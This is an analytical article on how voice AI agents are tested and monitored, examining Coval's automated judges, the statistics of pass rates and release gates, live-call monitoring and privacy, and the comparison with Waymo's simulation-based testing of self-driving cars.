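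Coval warns that audio judges cannot reliably assess the choice of words, and recommends text judges for that. But if the speech synthesis gets an amount wrong, both kinds of judge can miss it. A text judge that reads the agent's intended text is given the correct amount, and by Coval's own account an audio judge cannot reliably catch the difference.

In March 2026, ServiceNow published a framework for testing voice agents that, according to Hugging Face, scores them from the recording, the transcript and the log of tool calls. Automatic validators first check that the conversation is complete and that the simulated caller said what it was supposed to say. If either check fails, the software repeats the call. This keeps many of the simulator's mistakes out of the agent's score, but it could also make a confusing agent look better, because the validators may discard calls in which the agent's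 muddled questions led the caller off its instructions.

Judges that hear the audio can still be wrong, and Coval's guide gives no accuracy figures for them. Customers can measure accuracy themselves, because Coval's review tool also lets people label audio verdicts. For emotion, reviewers can mark each stretch of speech as neutral, angry, happy or sad. But the rewriting procedure on skills.sh works only with text judges, so customers would have to improve an audio question on their own.

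An audio judge also receives the transcript, so it could be rating tone from the words alone. A team could test this by recording the same sentence twice, once in a calm voice and once in an impatient one. If the judge rates the tone of both recordings the same, the sound isn't affecting its verdict.

### How the judge's errors change a pass rate

The pass rate is the share of test calls that meet the set criteria, and the judge's mistakes can move it a long way from the true figure. Let p be the true share of good calls, a the share of good calls that the judge passes and b the share of bad calls that it catches. The judge then passes a of the good calls and 1 − b of the bad ones:

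observed pass rate = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

In Coval's results from the 2025 study, the judge passes about 60% of good calls (a ≈ 0.60) and fails about 80% of bad ones (b ≈ 0.80). If an agent handles 950 of 1,000 calls well, the judge passes 570 of the 950 good calls and 10 of the 50 bad ones. The observed pass rate is then 58%, compared with a true rate of 95%. An agent that handled every call well would score about 60%.

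If a and b are known, a team can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (observed pass rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

With an observed rate of 0.58, this gives 0.38/0.40, or 0.95. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with a and b estimated from examples labelled by people. The corrected figure applies to the calls as a group and does not show which of the 420 rejected calls were good, so someone would still have to check them to find the real faults.

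A judge's errors can also make an agent look better than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. With this judge, an agent that always failed would score 30%, and one that never failed would score 90%. The score would be too high for any agent whose true success rate is below 75% and too low for any agent above that.

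The quantity a + b − 1 is the share of good calls the judge passes minus the share of bad calls it passes. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad calls equally often. For Coval's judges in the study it was about 0.4, so a five-point rise in an agent's true success rate would raise its observed pass rate by only about two points.

The correction restores the lost points, but dividing by 0.4 also magnifies random error. With 100 calls and an observed pass rate of 58%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way before the correction and 24 points after it, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 71% to 100%. With 1,000 calls, the corrected margin falls to about eight points, provided that a and b are exactly right.

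For a good agent, a is more important to get right than b. In the example with a 95% true rate, using 0.65 for a instead of 0.60 would lower the corrected figure to 84%, while using 0.85 for b instead of 0.80 would barely change it. Using 0.55 for a would give 109%, which is impossible and a sign that the inputs are wrong.

Good calls are plentiful, so a team can measure *a* by labelling a few hundred of them. Measuring *b* takes far more work, but the team needs it to know how many faults the judge misses. If 5% of calls are bad, reviewers would have to label about 820 random calls to find 41 faults, the number in the study.

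Both rates can also differ between agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using the same a and b for two models without a good reason. It also warns that when two models perform similarly, even a modest remaining error can make the worse one look better.

Suppose an agent's old version succeeds in 92% of calls and its new version in 90%. The new version speaks in shorter sentences, which the judge scores higher, so a rises from 0.60 to 0.65 while b stays at 0.80. The observed pass rates are then 56.8% for the old version and 60.5% for the new one. If the team corrects both with the old version's a and b, it gets 92% and 101%, so the worse version appears nine points better. To avoid this, people have to label calls from both versions.

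## Pass rates, release decisions and monitoring of live calls

A pass rate would be uncertain even if the automatic judge never made a mistake, because an agent's results vary from call to call. An agent that succeeds on only 5% of calls has a 5% chance of passing any one call, so a single success rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Coval's probabilistic evaluation therefore measures agents against a target success rate over many calls. Coval's *How to Test & Evaluate Voice Agents* (2025) suggests that 80% may be enough for some features while others need 99.9%, and its *From Self-Driving Cars to Voice AI* (2025) gives 95% as an example for bookings. Neither post gives a number of calls or a margin of error, and a team needs both to know whether its agent has reached its target.

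### How many calls it takes

If an agent passes 95 of 100 independent test calls, its true success rate is probably between 89% and 98%. Even if the true rate is 90%, a carer who phones a clinic eight times a year has a 57% chance of at least one failed call, assuming the calls are independent, because the chance that all eight succeed is only 43% (0.9 to the eighth power).

Rare failures are harder to rule out. If an agent fails in a share f of its calls, the chance that it completes 1,000 test calls without a failure is (1 − f) to the power 1,000, which is 5% when f is about 0.3%. After 1,000 calls without a failure, a company can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million customer calls would include about 3,000 failures. When no test call fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of calls. To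 show that an agent succeeds in 99.9% of calls, a team would therefore need about 3,000 test calls without a failure, and those calls would have to resemble real ones.

Coval advises new customers to start with one to three conversations per scenario. That is reasonable for learning the software, but an agent that passes one call in each of 20 scenarios could still have a true success rate as low as 86%.

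Comparing two versions takes more calls again. Suppose the old version of an agent passes 95 of 100 calls and the new one 91. If both really succeeded 93% of the time, their results would still differ by four or more in about a third of such comparisons. The usual formula for the number of calls per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.95 and 0.91, n is about 630. The formula assumes every call gets the right verdict. With a judge as error-prone as Coval's in the 2025 comparison, n would be about 15,000.

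### Why new scenarios count for more than repeats

These calculations treat every call as independent, but ten calls about the same request are not. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested text agents on 507 office and customer service tasks, running each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its 10,140 attempts, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 1.9 percentage points. If the attempts had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.5 points. The 10,140 attempts measured the agent's average success rate only as precisely as about 610 independent attempts would have.

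The result depended heavily on the task. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time and never passed 106 others. Running a task again reduces the uncertainty about that task, but not the uncertainty from having picked these tasks instead of others.

Suppose a clinic's agent succeeds every time on four-fifths of its requests and half the time on the rest, for an average of 90%. The table gives the approximate margin of error for three ways of testing the agent, calculated with Li and colleagues' formula, which separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

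| Scenarios | Calls per scenario | Total calls | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | ±13 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | ±12 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±6 points |

With only ten scenarios, making ten times as many calls barely improves the estimate of the pass rate. A hundred calls, each on a different scenario, give a better estimate than a thousand calls spread over ten scenarios.

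The same agent would succeed eight times in a row on about 80% of requests, rather than the 43% calculated above, because most requests never cause it any trouble. *τ-bench* (2024), a text-based forerunner of τ-Voice, introduced a measure of this consistency called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have completed only 2% of them on all eight attempts.

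Repeated tests still help identify which requests an agent handles inconsistently. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 scored almost the same on average in Li and colleagues' tests, 58% and 57%. But GPT-6 Astra got the same result all 20 times on 378 of the 507 tasks, and Kimi-K3 did so on only 99. A company using GPT-6 Astra could have human staff handle the requests it always fails, but a request that Kimi-K3 handled well in testing might fail later.

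Voice agents' results also vary a good deal across repeated attempts at the same scenario. In the benchmark by Bogavelli and colleagues, the share of scenarios a system passed on accuracy at least once exceeded the share it passed every time by a median of 44 percentage points.

Cekura reports even more striking gaps from 82 scenarios with three calls each. On the platform Vapi, for example, the agent completed the task in 97.6% of calls but passed all three calls in only 59.8% of scenarios. These two figures cannot measure the same kind of success. If only 2.4% of the 246 calls had failed, those six failures could have affected at most six scenarios, leaving at least 76 of the 82 (93%) with three passes. Agarwal (2026), a co-founder of Cekura, explains part of the mismatch in *CI/CD testing for voice AI agents*, noting that the completion rate leaves out calls without enough evidence of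 the outcome. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how much the agents' results vary.

### The release gate, step by step

Suppose a developer at the clinic rewrites the agent's instructions so that it offers the earliest appointment first. She keeps the instructions on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and submits the rewrite as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can check before accepting it. With the setup in Coval's tutorial, this automatically starts a test run. GitHub sends Coval the IDs of the agent, persona and test set to use, and Coval makes the calls. It makes one call per scenario by default, and a team can raise this to ten.

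The new version must already be running somewhere Coval can reach. The tutorial's simplest example does not deploy it, so if the agent's entry in Coval still has the clinic's live number, Coval will test the old version.

When the run ends, Coval returns an identifier, a status and a link to the results. The status "completed" means that the calls took place, and the tutorial describes no setting that would make the check fail below a certain pass rate. To make releases depend on the results, as Norwest says companies can, the clinic would have to add its own step that fetches the scores and reports a failure if they fall below a minimum. GitHub can then block the change. GitHub's *Setting code quality thresholds for pull requests* describes a similar rule for ordinary code, which lets a team require that tests cover a minimum share of the lines.

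The developer can compare the new version with the old one by opening both runs in a single Coval report. The report shows the average, median, 95th percentile, minimum and maximum for each version, but Coval mentions no margin of error in its documentation. Coval recommends using the 95th percentile to understand "worst-case performance", which works for latency but not for success. If a pass is scored as 1 and a failure as 0, an agent that passes one call in ten has a 95th percentile of 1.

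Comparing the two versions scenario by scenario is more informative than comparing their totals. If passes fall from 95 to 91, the new version might have failed four scenarios the old one passed and fixed none. If the change had made no difference overall, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 12.5%. The same fall could also come from seven new failures and three fixes, in which case the probability would be 34%. This method is called McNemar's test, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses it to compare agents that operate computers. The paper counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in every repeat, so that a single lucky success isn't counted as an improvement.

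### Gates that are too tight or too loose

Cekura's gate is stricter than a percentage threshold because, according to Agarwal, it blocks a change if any call in the chosen set fails. Cekura also recommends keeping the set small. It says six cases run in parallel can serve as a gate, while sixty become a nightly job that nobody reads.

The table shows how several rules would treat two changes to an agent that succeeds in 95% of calls. One change is harmless, and the other lowers the success rate to 91%. The calculation assumes that the calls are independent of one another.

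| Calls that must pass | Chance of blocking the harmless change | Chance of releasing the worse version |
|---|---|---|
| All 6 | 26% | 57% |
| All 60 | 95% | 0.3% |
| At least 95 of 100 | 38% | 10% |
| At least 85 of 100 | Under 0.1% | 98% |
| At least 586 of 630 | 1% | 4% |

Requiring 60 perfect calls would stop almost all work on the agent, including repairs, while accepting 85 passes out of 100 would miss nearly every moderate decline. Six calls are unlikely to reveal a four-point fall, but they take only a few minutes and would reveal a change that broke booking altogether.

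The 630-call rule makes few mistakes of either kind, but it is slow. Coval's tool for GitHub can run up to five calls at a time, so 630 three-minute calls would take more than six hours. By default, GitHub waits ten minutes for the results, enough for about 15 such calls. At Cekura's price of $0.25 a minute, the full test would cost about $470. That is affordable before a major release but not for every change of wording, so a team could run a handful of calls on each change and the full test before release.

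A release threshold that is slightly too strict can become too lenient in practice, because a developer whose change fails may blame bad luck and run the test again. Under the rule of 95 passes in 100, a version that succeeds 91% of the time has a 10% chance of release with one attempt, but a 28% chance with three. The team should decide before the test how many calls to make, and count them all.

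The test itself causes some failures. Bogavelli and colleagues checked the calls made with four of their systems and had to repeat 12% because the simulated caller had made a mistake. In an example from OpenAI's guide to testing voice agents, the agent appeared to have answered only three of four remarks because the scoring software had counted the caller's goodbye twice. The guide recommends checking whether the agent, the test equipment or the scoring caused a failure before changing anything, and then changing one thing at a time. A developer who rewrites the instructions and switches language models together cannot tell which change made the results worse.

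Vapi's *Run and maintain tests* suggests keeping two sets of tests. Regression tests, which should keep passing, cover what the agent already does reliably. Improvement tests cover what it cannot yet do reliably, so failures there need not delay a release. Once the agent can reliably handle one of the harder requests, the team moves that test to the regression set. This lets a company test difficult calls without lowering its standard for easy ones.

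### When the supplier changes the model

A release gate runs only when the customer changes something. If the supplier of the language model replaces it with a new version, the clinic's code stays the same, so nobody opens a pull request on GitHub and no test starts. Even if the new model is better on average, it may handle the clinic's instructions differently, for example by booking an appointment before the patient has confirmed it.

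Agarwal recommends scheduled tests for this reason. Coval's tutorial includes one that runs at 2 a.m. every day and makes five calls per scenario, or 100 calls a night with 20 scenarios. If the agent normally passes 95% of calls and the clinic sets an alert for any night with fewer than 92 passes, the clinic would get a false alarm on about 6% of nights, or roughly twice a month. If the new model lowered the pass rate to 91%, the alert would go off on 55% of nights, so the clinic would have an 80% chance of noticing within two nights and a 91% chance within three.

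By then, patients have been talking to the new model for days. The clinic can no longer block the release, so it needs a fallback, such as an older version of the model, a second supplier or staff who can take the calls. Some suppliers offer fixed versions of their models, which let a clinic test the replacement before it switches, at least until the supplier withdraws the old version.

### What monitoring adds

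To monitor live calls, a company sends Coval the transcript of each call, with or without the recording, and Coval applies the same measures it uses in simulations. The company chooses a default set of measures for all calls and can add rules that apply extra measures to certain calls. For example, a clinic might check how the agent handled a complaint only if an earlier measure had identified one. Coval alerts the team when a score drops.

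Coval can tell who is speaking when the agent and the caller are recorded on separate channels. If both are on a single channel, a language model identifies the speaker from the words, which Coval says is typically accurate but less reliable. A mistake could attribute the caller's rude remark to the agent.

Monitoring can reveal requests that nobody thought to simulate. Coval's 2025 post describes agents that spoke English to callers with a German accent but a mixture of Spanish and Italian to callers with an Italian accent. A team that had tested only the German accent would first discover this on a live call. Live calls also show how common each type of request is.

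An agent's pass rate depends on the mix of requests in the test set, which may differ from the mix in real calls. Suppose a clinic's agent succeeds in 98% of booking calls, 96% of cancellations and 40% of calls about medical test results. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, the pass rate is 78%. If monitoring shows that 70% of real calls are bookings, 25% are cancellations and 5% are about medical test results, the expected success rate is about 95%. Both figures are correct, but the 78% pass rate would badly underestimate how many patients get what they called for.

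Live calls are in some ways harder to score than simulated ones. Whoever writes a simulated scenario knows what the caller wants and what the appointment calendar should contain afterwards. On a live call, the company has to infer what the caller wants from the conversation, and callers sound satisfied when they believe a false confirmation. In its post, Coval recommends choosing calls for human review by warning signs such as unusual delays or a drop in the customer's mood, "rather than random sampling". This finds more faults per hour of listening, but a team cannot estimate its overall success rate from calls it picked because they looked bad.

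### The harm done before an alert

Coval scores a live call after it has ended, so monitoring cannot help that caller and can only limit how many others have the same problem. Coval's *Evaluation isn't a gate. It's an engine* describes an unnamed customer that changed its agent's instructions on a Tuesday. By Thursday, the share of bookings completed had fallen by 12%, and Coval says the customer had no way to detect this. Coval doesn't give the original rate or explain how the fall was eventually discovered. If the rate fell from 80% to about 70%, detecting the change would take about 310 calls per version, according to the formula above.

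A smaller fall in the success rate takes longer to detect. If the clinic's agent takes 200 calls a day, it needs just over three days to collect the 630 calls required to detect a fall from 95% to 91%. About 57 of those calls would go wrong, 25 more than at the old rate. A bank that takes 20,000 calls a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, would discover the fault in about 45 minutes, but after the same number of bad calls. Those 25 extra errors may be tolerable if the agent gives a wrong opening time, but not if it cancels the wrong patients' appointments. A company therefore has good reason to test actions such as cancellations heavily before launch and to require a person's approval for the riskiest.

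Monitoring can also help a company repair the damage from its agent's mistakes. Coval lets customers apply a new measure to calls it has already scored, up to 500 at a time. If the clinic learns in June that its agent has been quoting an old fee since April, it can create a measure that flags the old fee, run it on the stored calls and phone the patients who were misinformed. The measure needs only accurate transcripts of the calls.

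### Turning failed calls into tests

Norwest expects testing to keep improving as failed live calls are added to the test set. That is plausible for known faults. For example, a team that has fixed an agent that confused two doctors with the same surname will want to know if a later change brings the fault back.

The additions also make the test set harder than the calls the agent usually gets. Suppose an agent passes 95 of 100 scenarios, and the team adds 20 live calls that it failed. After repairs, the agent passes ten of these and still passes the original 95. It has improved, but its pass rate has fallen from 95% to 87.5%. To track progress from month to month, the team has to keep an unchanged set alongside the growing one.

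A developer might also fix only the failing example, for instance by adding an instruction to ask for the first name whenever a patient mentions Dr Patel. The agent would then pass the new test but still confuse the two Dr Singhs. Testing several variations with other names would expose this and provide more information than repeating the Patel call.

### Recordings of real people

Monitoring live calls sends recordings of real callers to another company. A recording of a call to a clinic may contain a patient's voice, date of birth and symptoms, whereas simulated callers have invented names and illnesses. Cekura advises buyers to ask where a testing company stores call audio and who can access it. It also lists two safeguards: removing personal details and running the software on the customer's own systems.

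Removing details from calls and sending only a transcript both limit what can be tested. If software deletes every name and booking code, nobody can check later whether the agent got them right, and these are among the details agents most often get wrong. Without the audio, Coval cannot measure interruptions or make a new transcript to compare with the old one. A clinic could keep the full recordings on its own systems for a short time, check the names and codes there, and send Coval only what it needs for the other measures.

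A failed call that becomes a test scenario can outlast the original recording and may stay in the test set for years, where developers and outside contractors can read it. Coval also lets users publish reports through a link that anyone can open without an account, and it suggests sharing test results with potential customers. A team should therefore replace the patient's details before it saves the scenario. The fault may depend on those details, so the team should choose the replacements carefully. If the agent failed because it transcribed "Marc" as "Mark", a test with a patient called Susan will pass. Using "Erik" and "Eric" instead would preserve the problem without identifying the patient.

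## The argument from self-driving cars

Hopkins argues that the self-driving industry has already worked out how to test systems like voice agents. In TechCrunch's *Coval evaluates AI voice and chat agents like self-driving cars*, she says people elsewhere in the AI industry told her they had to invent their testing methods from first principles. In her view, self-driving companies had just spent ten years doing that.

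Coval, its backers and Hopkins herself each give parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Self-driving cars and voice agents both act on their own in conditions that nobody can list in advance.
2. Both join parts that perceive, decide and act.
3. Nobody can test either one by hand at the scale it needs.
4. Simulation made self-driving cars dependable.
5. Simulation will therefore make voice agents dependable too.

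In its seed-round announcement, Coval calls a self-driving car "essentially an agent on wheels", because both have countless possible routes from start to finish. In the Heavybit podcast interview *Ep. #35, Wisdom with Brooke Hopkins of Coval*, Hopkins compares a customer's request to an intersection that a car crosses every day but that is slightly different each time. In its June release, Coval likens a voice agent's listening, reasoning and speaking to a car's perception, planning and controls. It also credits a "simulation-first discipline" with making autonomous vehicles safe for public roads, which is the boldest of the five claims. The argument leads to the aim Coval states in its seed-round announcement, which is to make voice agents as reliable as self-driving cars.

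Coval's launch post on the website of Y Combinator, where Harj Taggar is the company's primary partner, also says that early self-driving companies relied on manual tests on racetracks and city streets before moving to simulation.

### What Hopkins took from Waymo

Norwest says Hopkins designed databases, managed 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes) of data and built the software that scheduled simulations across many computers. Much of this work applies to testing telephone calls, because storing and comparing thousands of test runs is similar whatever is being tested. But Coval had to replace the simulated road users with simulated callers.

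Hopkins (2025), in *From Self-driving to Autonomous Voice Agents*, describes three stages in the testing of self-driving cars. At first, people drove the car around and noted what went wrong. Engineers then wrote tests that specified exactly what should happen in a given scene, but these took a lot of work to maintain and soon went out of date. Finally, the industry began to run many simulations and count how often a type of event occurred. Hopkins calls large-scale simulation "the huge unlock" for self-driving, though she admits she is biased.

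Hopkins illustrates the daily work with a car that fails to stop at a stop sign. An engineer reproduces the fault in simulation, changes the code and sees the car stop. But the change may have made the car stop every ten seconds, so the engineer runs a larger set of scenes to check. More tests follow before and after the code is merged into the main version, and again before a release. She also recommends repeating a failed scenario, perhaps 100 times, to see whether it fails once, half the time or almost always.

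### What simulation does at Waymo

Waymo relied on simulation well before Hopkins arrived. In 2017, as many as 25,000 virtual cars drove up to 8 million miles a day (Waymo, 2017). By April 2020, Waymo had driven 15 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on public roads, according to its *Off road, but not offline* (2020). It tested every software change in simulation before putting it in a car.

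The simplest method is to replay a log, a recording of what the car's sensors detected on a real drive. If the log shows a left turn across traffic, an engineer can run new software on it and see whether the car would still turn. The engineer can then alter the scene by adding a cyclist or speeding up an oncoming car.

A replay of a recorded drive stops being realistic once the new software behaves differently from the old. If the car now brakes earlier, the recorded car behind it will drive through it. Waymo therefore makes the other simulated road users react. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares a replay to stepping into a video in which the traffic doesn't respond to what the car does. A recorded caller can't respond to changes in a voice agent either, so Coval's argument for callers that respond comes directly from driving.

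*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes tests in thousands of emergencies, many of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo compares its car with a simulated human driver whose reaction time and braking come from studies of real driving. Waymo also estimates how often the car would crash without anyone at the wheel. It either reruns old logs with new software or sends out a car with a trained operator and, if the operator takes over, simulates what would have happened otherwise.

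The simulator needs testing too. Waymo brakes a real car hard on a closed course and checks that the simulated car behaves the same way. For other drivers, it compares the range of simulated behaviour with the real range. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) gives the example of a tailgater who usually brakes in time but sometimes doesn't. As engineers simulate more variations, the mix of outcomes should approach the mix on real roads.

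In February, Waymo (2026) announced its latest simulator, which generates camera and lidar (laser distance measurement) data for scenes its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

### The evidence from real roads

Waymo's public evidence of safety is mainly its cars' crash rate per mile driven on real streets without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles. Waymo compares their crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for where its cars drive most.

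| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers over the same distance. The reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on fewer events than one might expect from the mileage. Waymo counts 55 fewer of these crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58.

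Waymo calculated these figures itself, but outsiders can check many of them because federal rules require the company to report its crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, analyzed about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

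*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

### Whether simulation made the cars safe

The crash rates are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, but much weaker evidence that simulation is the reason. Waymo also used better sensors, detailed maps, years of supervised driving and a gradual expansion from one city to the next, and crash counts can't separate the effects of these from the effect of simulation.

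The record of Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, shows that simulation is not enough by itself. Cruise said its vehicles completed more than 250,000 simulations and closed-course tests before they went on public roads, according to *How autonomous vehicle simulation works*. Yet *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco crashed more often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often. Cruise had about 59 and 64 crashes per million miles under its two permits, and Waymo had 14. The exact rates are uncertain because Cruise had driven only about 750,000 driverless miles and Waymo about a million, but the gap is large.

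Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that no amount of simulation can replicate what a car encounters when driving fully autonomously, and the company repeated the point in August 2026. Coval's release therefore claims more for simulation than Waymo does, even though Coval took the method from Waymo.

A good reply is that a company has no driverless miles before its first driverless trip. By September 2020, Waymo had only 74,000. An average human driver would have about 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, at the rate Waymo now uses for Phoenix, where its driverless service began. Even a perfect record would have proved almost nothing, so Waymo had to use other evidence to decide whether to remove the human driver. Webb and colleagues say that Waymo needed both simulation and real driving to decide confidently, because neither was enough on its own.

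A more defensible version of the fourth step is that simulation helped Waymo find faults and decide when to take the risk, and real driving later showed that the decision was sound. Twilio's *From autonomous cars to autonomous voice agents*, a summary of a conference talk, comes close to this version by crediting simulation, structured evaluation, safety systems and monitoring together. If this version is right, a clinic should simulate first, launch on a small scale and keep counting failures on real calls.

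### Where calls differ from traffic

The first step of the argument is true of both self-driving cars and voice agents, but Waymo has more control over the conditions its cars meet. It does not let riders choose a destination outside the area its cars are ready for. A clinic can limit what its agent can do, but it cannot stop a caller from asking about chest pain while booking an appointment.

Physics also limits what can happen on a road. A pedestrian cannot cross three lanes in half a second, whereas a caller can change the subject at any moment. The difference is not absolute, because road users are people too. Webb and colleagues acknowledge uncertainty about how pedestrians and cyclists will react. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* has a section headed "Driving as a Conversation", which presents Waymo research that predicts traffic with a model similar to a language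 model. But by 2020 Waymo could check its simulated road users against 20 million miles of its own driving. A new voice agent has no calls of its own to check simulated callers against, and agents have often done better in tests with simulated customers than with real people.

The second step, that both systems join similar parts, adds little support to the argument. Hopkins told Heavybit that agents should be tested on whether they achieve the right outcome, whatever their design. A speech-to-speech agent has no separate listening and speaking parts, but a simulated caller can test it in the same way. The comparison is more useful for showing how testers can save effort. A tester can tell a car's planning software that a person is crossing without drawing the person, just as a tester can check an agent's reasoning in text.

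The comparison of parts also leaves out a difference in design. Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, so one sensor can detect what another misses, and a separate safety system checks every planned path before the car follows it. A voice agent has only the audio from one telephone line. If it mishears "fifteen" as "fifty", it has no second sensor to correct the error, though it can ask the caller to confirm the amount. A company can also add a check before each tool call, and Hopkins recommends such safeguards.

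The claim that nobody can test by hand is much stronger for cars than for voice agents. Human drivers in Phoenix have about 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does better, a company would need about 30 million miles without such a crash. At 25 miles an hour, one car would take about 137 years of non-stop driving. To show that a voice agent fails in fewer than 1% of calls, a team would need about 300 calls without a failure, or 15 hours at three minutes each. People can do that before a launch, but not for every change in the agent's instructions. Hopkins would keep manual testing for questions that need human judgement.

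Testing for rare failures does require automation, and more of it than Hopkins suggests. In the Heavybit interview, the host describes the method as running 1,000 simulations and getting bad outcomes below 0.1%, and Hopkins agrees. But a rate below 0.1% in 1,000 simulations means no bad outcomes, and 1,000 simulations without one are too few to show that the true failure rate is that low.

Failures are also harder to recognise in conversation. Even crashes take some judgement to classify. IIHS's researchers decided that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. But an injury or an inflated airbag is hard to dispute, and a wrong entry in a booking system is almost as clear. Listeners may disagree about whether an agent was patient or ended the call too soon. There is also no agreed human benchmark. Waymo can compare its cars with human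 drivers, but a clinic that knows its agent completes 90% of calls may not know what percentage its receptionists complete.

Waymo tests its own car, whereas Coval usually tests an agent that another company built. Waymo's engineers have the sensor logs and the code, so they can change one line and run the same moment again. Its on-call staff can take cars off the road at any hour. Coval hears only what a caller would hear unless it has a trace, which is a record of the agent's internal steps. The customer decides whether to fix any faults Coval finds.

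### A pedestrian and a change of mind

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 miles an hour and stops there. If the software needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 14.5 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 13 miles an hour. A human driver who braked equally hard but took a full second to react would hit him at about 24. The software fails to avoid the crash but does better than the human driver. If the pedestrian stepped out 20 metres ahead, the software would stop the car with more than five metres to spare.

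An engineer can repeat this with every plausible distance, walking speed and road surface. Each run produces an impact speed, which is zero if the car stops in time. If the engineer chooses the distances and speeds in proportion to how often they occur on real roads, the engineer can also estimate how often the car would hit someone.

Suppose a patient tells a clinic's agent, "Move me to Tuesday, no, wait, Wednesday." If she pauses for half a second after "Tuesday" and the agent replies after 0.3 seconds of silence, it will interrupt her. That does little harm if the agent has only searched for free slots on Tuesday, but more if it has already changed the booking. The tester can vary the length of the pause and then check that the calendar shows only one appointment, on Wednesday. So far, the two tests are similar.

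But the patient might say, "Tuesday, or actually, just leave it." She could mean that she wants to keep her Thursday appointment or that she no longer wants one. No calculation can settle which, so the agent should ask, whereas the car has no time to ask the pedestrian anything. If she answers "Never mind" and hangs up, some listeners would blame the agent and others would not.

The tester also has to guess how often callers change their minds and how long they pause. Until the clinic has enough recordings to replace these guesses, simulated calls can show that the agent mishandles a change of mind, but not how many patients the problem will affect.

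### Where calls are easier than driving

Coval's task is easier than Waymo's in some ways, the most important being that a failed call usually does less harm. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that a car has no refresh button (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). But a clinic can usually correct a wrong appointment if someone notices in time.

The difference in harm also makes "as reliable as self-driving cars" a strange target. At Waymo's current rate, about one five-mile trip in 300,000 would involve an injury crash, while the best voice agents fail at least one benchmark task in 20. Companies can still use these agents because most failures hurt nobody, although a few, such as a missed emergency, could be as serious as a crash.

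An agent can also hand a difficult call to a person. When a Waymo car requests help with an unusual scene, remote staff can advise it but cannot steer it, and the car must handle anything urgent by itself. A voice agent can succeed without solving every problem, as long as it recognises when to transfer the call and someone is there to answer. A simulated caller can easily test the first condition.

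Calls are also cheaper to simulate realistically. Waymo has to generate everything the car's cameras and lidar would detect, while Coval can dial the agent's real number over a real telephone line and only has to simulate the caller. At Cekura's price, 1,000 three-minute calls would cost $750. Cost becomes a problem only at extreme levels of reliability. Hopkins mentions "six nines", or one failure in a million, for the most critical tasks. Showing that would take about three million calls without a failure and cost $2.25 million at the same price.

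Simulation is also less essential for voice agents because the stakes are lower. Waymo could not responsibly learn about pedestrians by letting an untested car drive among them, but a clinic can let its agent take a few routine calls while a receptionist listens, and learn within days how real patients change their minds. Norwest calls self-driving "a harder version of the same problem". Self-driving is more dangerous and costs more to simulate, but it is often easier to tell whether a car has hit someone than whether a caller got what she wanted.

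## The market for testing and the independence of the tester

Coval's investors will do well only if companies run a great many voice agents and are willing to pay an outsider to test them. Coval and Norwest published four figures in June to support that bet, but none measures spending on testing, and none clearly covers voice agents alone.

### Where the market figures come from

The "more than $7 billion" that went into voice AI in the first quarter of 2026 is venture capital, so it reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' spending. Coval gives no source for the figure, but *Voice AI Investment Surges as Enterprise Applications Gain Traction* (Renbarger, 2026) had reported the same total two months earlier. The category is broad, and Renbarger's examples include Synthesia, which makes video presenters, and Runway, which is known for its video models.

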